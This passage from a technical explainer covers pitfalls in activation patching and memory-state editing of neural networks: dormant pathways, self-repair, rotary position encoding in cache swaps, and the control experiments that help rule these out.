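Both edits have the intended result, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. So although a specific, predicted change in behaviour makes general damage an unlikely explanation, it doesn't prove that the network normally works this way.

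As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The total falls to 0, and they conclude that the unnatural part of the edit caused the effect. But no input produces this mixture either, and the network doesn't classify it as A. They also suggest checking which units the edit switches on, which is more informative in this case.

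The effect of an unnatural state can also depend on later input. In an extended version of the example, the same edit produces class A in some contexts and an unintended third class in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an edit in several contexts. In an agent, an edit that looks harmless at the next step could affect its behavior much later.

### A direction that borrows its effect

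Researchers often patch a single direction in a state, sometimes one trained to have the largest possible effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a direction can mislead. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first records a fact but does not affect the output. The second would change the output if it were not 0, but it is always 0. The donor's state is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (−1, 0).

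Copying either number alone has no effect, because nothing reads the first and the second is the same in both runs. Now the researcher patches along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor's component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

$$\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$$

and the recipient's state becomes (0, 1). The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The diagonal took its information from a number that nothing reads and its influence from one that never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the second part a dormant pathway. This could happen in a state-space model if a fact remains in the state along directions that the layer's readout ignores.

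They found a likely case in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed some milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers trained directions to carry information about which name came first, then patched them between prompts with the names in opposite orders. In the table, 100% means the patch removed the model's average preference for the correct name.

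| What the researchers copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's internal activations in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One trained direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

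Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying only one direction in them removed nearly half of the preference for it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but think this is probably uncommon.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a patch that changes 4% of answers has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that moving half of the preference matters even if few answers change, because several components may share a signal. Wu and colleagues also recommend testing trained directions on new examples. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may only produce one particular answer.

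The reply also questions the test in the third row of the table, which removes the part of a direction that later computation ignores and checks whether the effect survives. In a toy network, an input $x$ produces the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so the third value carries the input to the output. When Wu and colleagues patched the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output became 5. After they removed the ignored part of the direction, the output was only 1.8, so the test would reject the true carrier.

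However, this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. Rescaling the misleading direction in this network also gives 5, so the test can't separate the two. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component, as in the first two rows of the table, is a useful second check.

### When the rest of the model makes up for an edit

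A patch can also have too little effect. A vote among three copies hides a change to one of them. The Sokoban agent often recovered from a bad plan because it could still see the board. In language models, later components can partly replace a missing contribution, which researchers call self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by comparing an attention head's direct contribution to the right word's score with the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but its strength varied greatly between tokens. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing one contribution tends to shrink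 the total, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

McGrath and colleagues left open what the compensating layers respond to. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these components don't switch on after the damage, because they were already working against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true, and changed the one or two neurons that carried about half of each verdict. They did this by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves a neuron at its own value, −1 gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

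$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3 (invented figures). The component then lowers the score by 2 in a normal run and raises it by 1 at a dose of 0. Someone who tested only the second case would think the component was compensating for the intervention. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so this ratio may not be typical. They also studied only one task and one token position, not memory over time.

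Setting a value to zero isn't a neutral way to remove it. If a neuron's value is 10 in one run and 12 in the matching run, zero is far outside the natural range. Testing several values between those of the two runs is safer, and can show whether an effect grows steadily or appears only at the extremes.

A model may also seem to repair an edit when it simply lacks the memory to retain it. Sun and colleagues repeatedly pushed the residual stream at layer 24 or 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers towards a persona, and found that the model undid nearly all of each push within one step. But the residual stream starts afresh at every token, and an edit that late changes the cache in only a few layers, so there may have been little to carry the push forward.

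When editing a memory state has little effect, the state may be irrelevant, or the rest of the system may have repaired the edit. To tell which, a researcher can patch all suspected copies of the information together, or hold later components at their original values while measuring the edit's effect. In an agent, it also helps to score the first decision that depends on the edited fact, before new observations can correct the memory.

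### One swap, many facts

Copying a whole memory avoids mixed states, but it changes everything the memory contains. Suppose a donor conversation is in German, with an angry customer, about an order that has shipped. If the recipient then refuses to cancel an order, the copied shipping status may be responsible, or the copied information about the customer's anger may have made the recipient more cautious. Copying can also transfer text the donor generated, as it did in the experiment with the nurse and Priya.

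One control is to choose a donor that differs in only one fact. Another is to look for behaviour that only one of the facts would produce, such as walking to the location of the donor's key. Neither is perfect, since changing one word of a prompt can alter many later cache entries.

### Why a cached key belongs to a position

Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. For example, if queries and keys have two numbers each and the rotation is 10° per position, the model rotates a key at position 12 by 120° and a query at position 14 by 140°. If the two were unit vectors pointing the same way before the rotation, they are now 20° apart, and their match score is cos 20° ≈ 0.94. The score would be the same at positions 112 and 114, because only the distance between the positions matters.

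Suppose a researcher replaces this key with one from position 3 of a donor prompt. That key still has its old rotation of 30°, so it is 110° from the query, and the score is −0.34. It will get much less weight, even if it holds the right information. Real keys contain many pairs of numbers that rotate at different speeds, but the problem is the same. As *KVBoost* (2026) notes, a key cached at position 50 must be rotated by another 1,000 positions before a model can use it at position 1,050.

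The correction removes the old rotation and applies the new one. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) writes it as

$$K' = R_{p'}R_p^{-1}K, \qquad V' = V$$

where $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, and $p'$ is the new position. *KVLink* (2025) instead stores keys without any rotation and applies it when the model uses them. Neither method removes the influence of the donor's earlier text on the stored keys and values, for which *Kamera* (2026) adds a separate correction. For experiments, the simplest precaution is to use prompts with the same number of tokens, so that every key keeps its position.

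Sun and colleagues also shuffled the entries in the nurse's cache, or shifted them by up to five places, and found almost none of Priya's phrases in the answers, which they describe as a failure to transfer the persona. These caches contained nothing from Priya's run, and the text stayed fluent and on topic, so the result is weak evidence about position. Attention adds up the entries regardless of their storage order, so reordering a finished cache changes nothing if every key keeps its rotation and its own value. A shuffle or shift does damage when it separates keys from their values, or gives keys rotations that don't match their place in the text.

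### Adding a cache instead of replacing one

Even genuine keys at the right positions can fail. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 66.5% of questions correctly when it read the full passages and 18% when the answers were blanked out. They then replaced each key in the full passage's cache with the most similar of 6,000 keys that the model had produced while reading other texts. The model got every question wrong. Moving the keys only a quarter of the way towards these substitutes reduced accuracy to 11%.

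When the model instead kept its cache of the blanked passage and could also attend to a cache of the full one, it answered 55.5% of questions correctly without any training. With a small trained adapter, its accuracy rose to 69.5%, statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy when reading the full passage. When the added cache also came from the blanked passage, accuracy stayed at 18.5–20%.

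Deng and colleagues conclude that models should add a shared cache to their own instead of replacing it. But the comparison is uneven, because the replacement keys were approximations, while the added cache was an exact record of a passage containing the answer. With its own exact keys from the full passage, the model scored the full 66.5%. Although each substitute key was natural, together they formed a cache that no single text would produce. The result is therefore a warning about approximate and mixed caches, and doesn't contradict the successful swaps between matched prompts. Adding a cache didn't help when it came from a different family of models, where accuracy was at most 8%, no better than the control.

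### What each control rules out

| Control | What it helps rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write a run's own state back into it | Damage from the copying procedure | The program may ignore the copied state |
| Use a donor that differs only in an irrelevant fact | Effects of receiving any foreign state | The fact may matter to the model after all |
| Make a random edit of equal size | Effects of size alone | Most random directions barely affect the output |
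| Make the same edit at the wrong time | A general push towards one answer | A late edit may fail because the model has already stored its conclusion |
| Remove part of the memory, then restore it | Permanent damage from the removal | The agent may already have done something it can't undo |
| Take donor states from valid histories | Values that no input would produce | Copying only part of a state can still create an unnatural mixture |

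Writing a run's own state back should change nothing, but the result looks the same if the software silently discards the copy, as happened with some hybrid models. Researchers should therefore also copy in a donor's complete memory and check that the recipient then acts like the donor.

Random edits are often too weak a control. In a state with 1,000 numbers, a random vector has on average only a thousandth of its squared length along any given direction, so it will usually barely change the state along the few directions that matter. A direction that encodes an unrelated fact is a stricter control. Lindsey used a similar control, injecting an unrelated word when testing whether Claude would disown "bread".

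Supplying activations from the wrong donor can show that a convincing result is misleading. In another experiment by Deng and colleagues, a trained mechanism for sharing activations answered 67.7% of questions correctly. When they supplied activations from a different question, it still got 30% right, compared with 19% when it received nothing useful. The mechanism had partly learned to produce likely answers regardless of what it received. A different version scored 45.4% but fell to 6.9% with the wrong activations, which is better evidence that it used the activations it was given.

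Timing and restoration controls are most useful when the experimenter predicts their results first. If a memory stores a target that the agent needs at step 20, changing the target at step 15 should redirect the agent, but changing it at step 25 should not. If clearing the target at step 15 causes a failure, restoring it at step 18 should prevent the failure, but restoring an unrelated part of the memory should not.

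A donor history is valid if the agent could have experienced it under the normal rules of its task. This excludes replayed recordings that contradict the agent's own actions. When the researcher copies the whole memory, using valid histories is the best protection against off-distribution states.

### The same problems with changed inputs

Changing an input avoids several of these faults. The model computes the new memory state through its ordinary processing, so the state is natural if the input is. Each key gets the correct rotation for its position, and later cache entries reflect the changed fact instead of carrying over conclusions drawn from the old one. The researcher also doesn't have to choose a direction to intervene along, which removes the risk of accidentally activating a dormant pathway that way.

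However, the many-facts problem is worse with a changed input, because everything downstream changes too, including any backup copies. If the replacement has a different number of tokens, the later text also moves to new positions.
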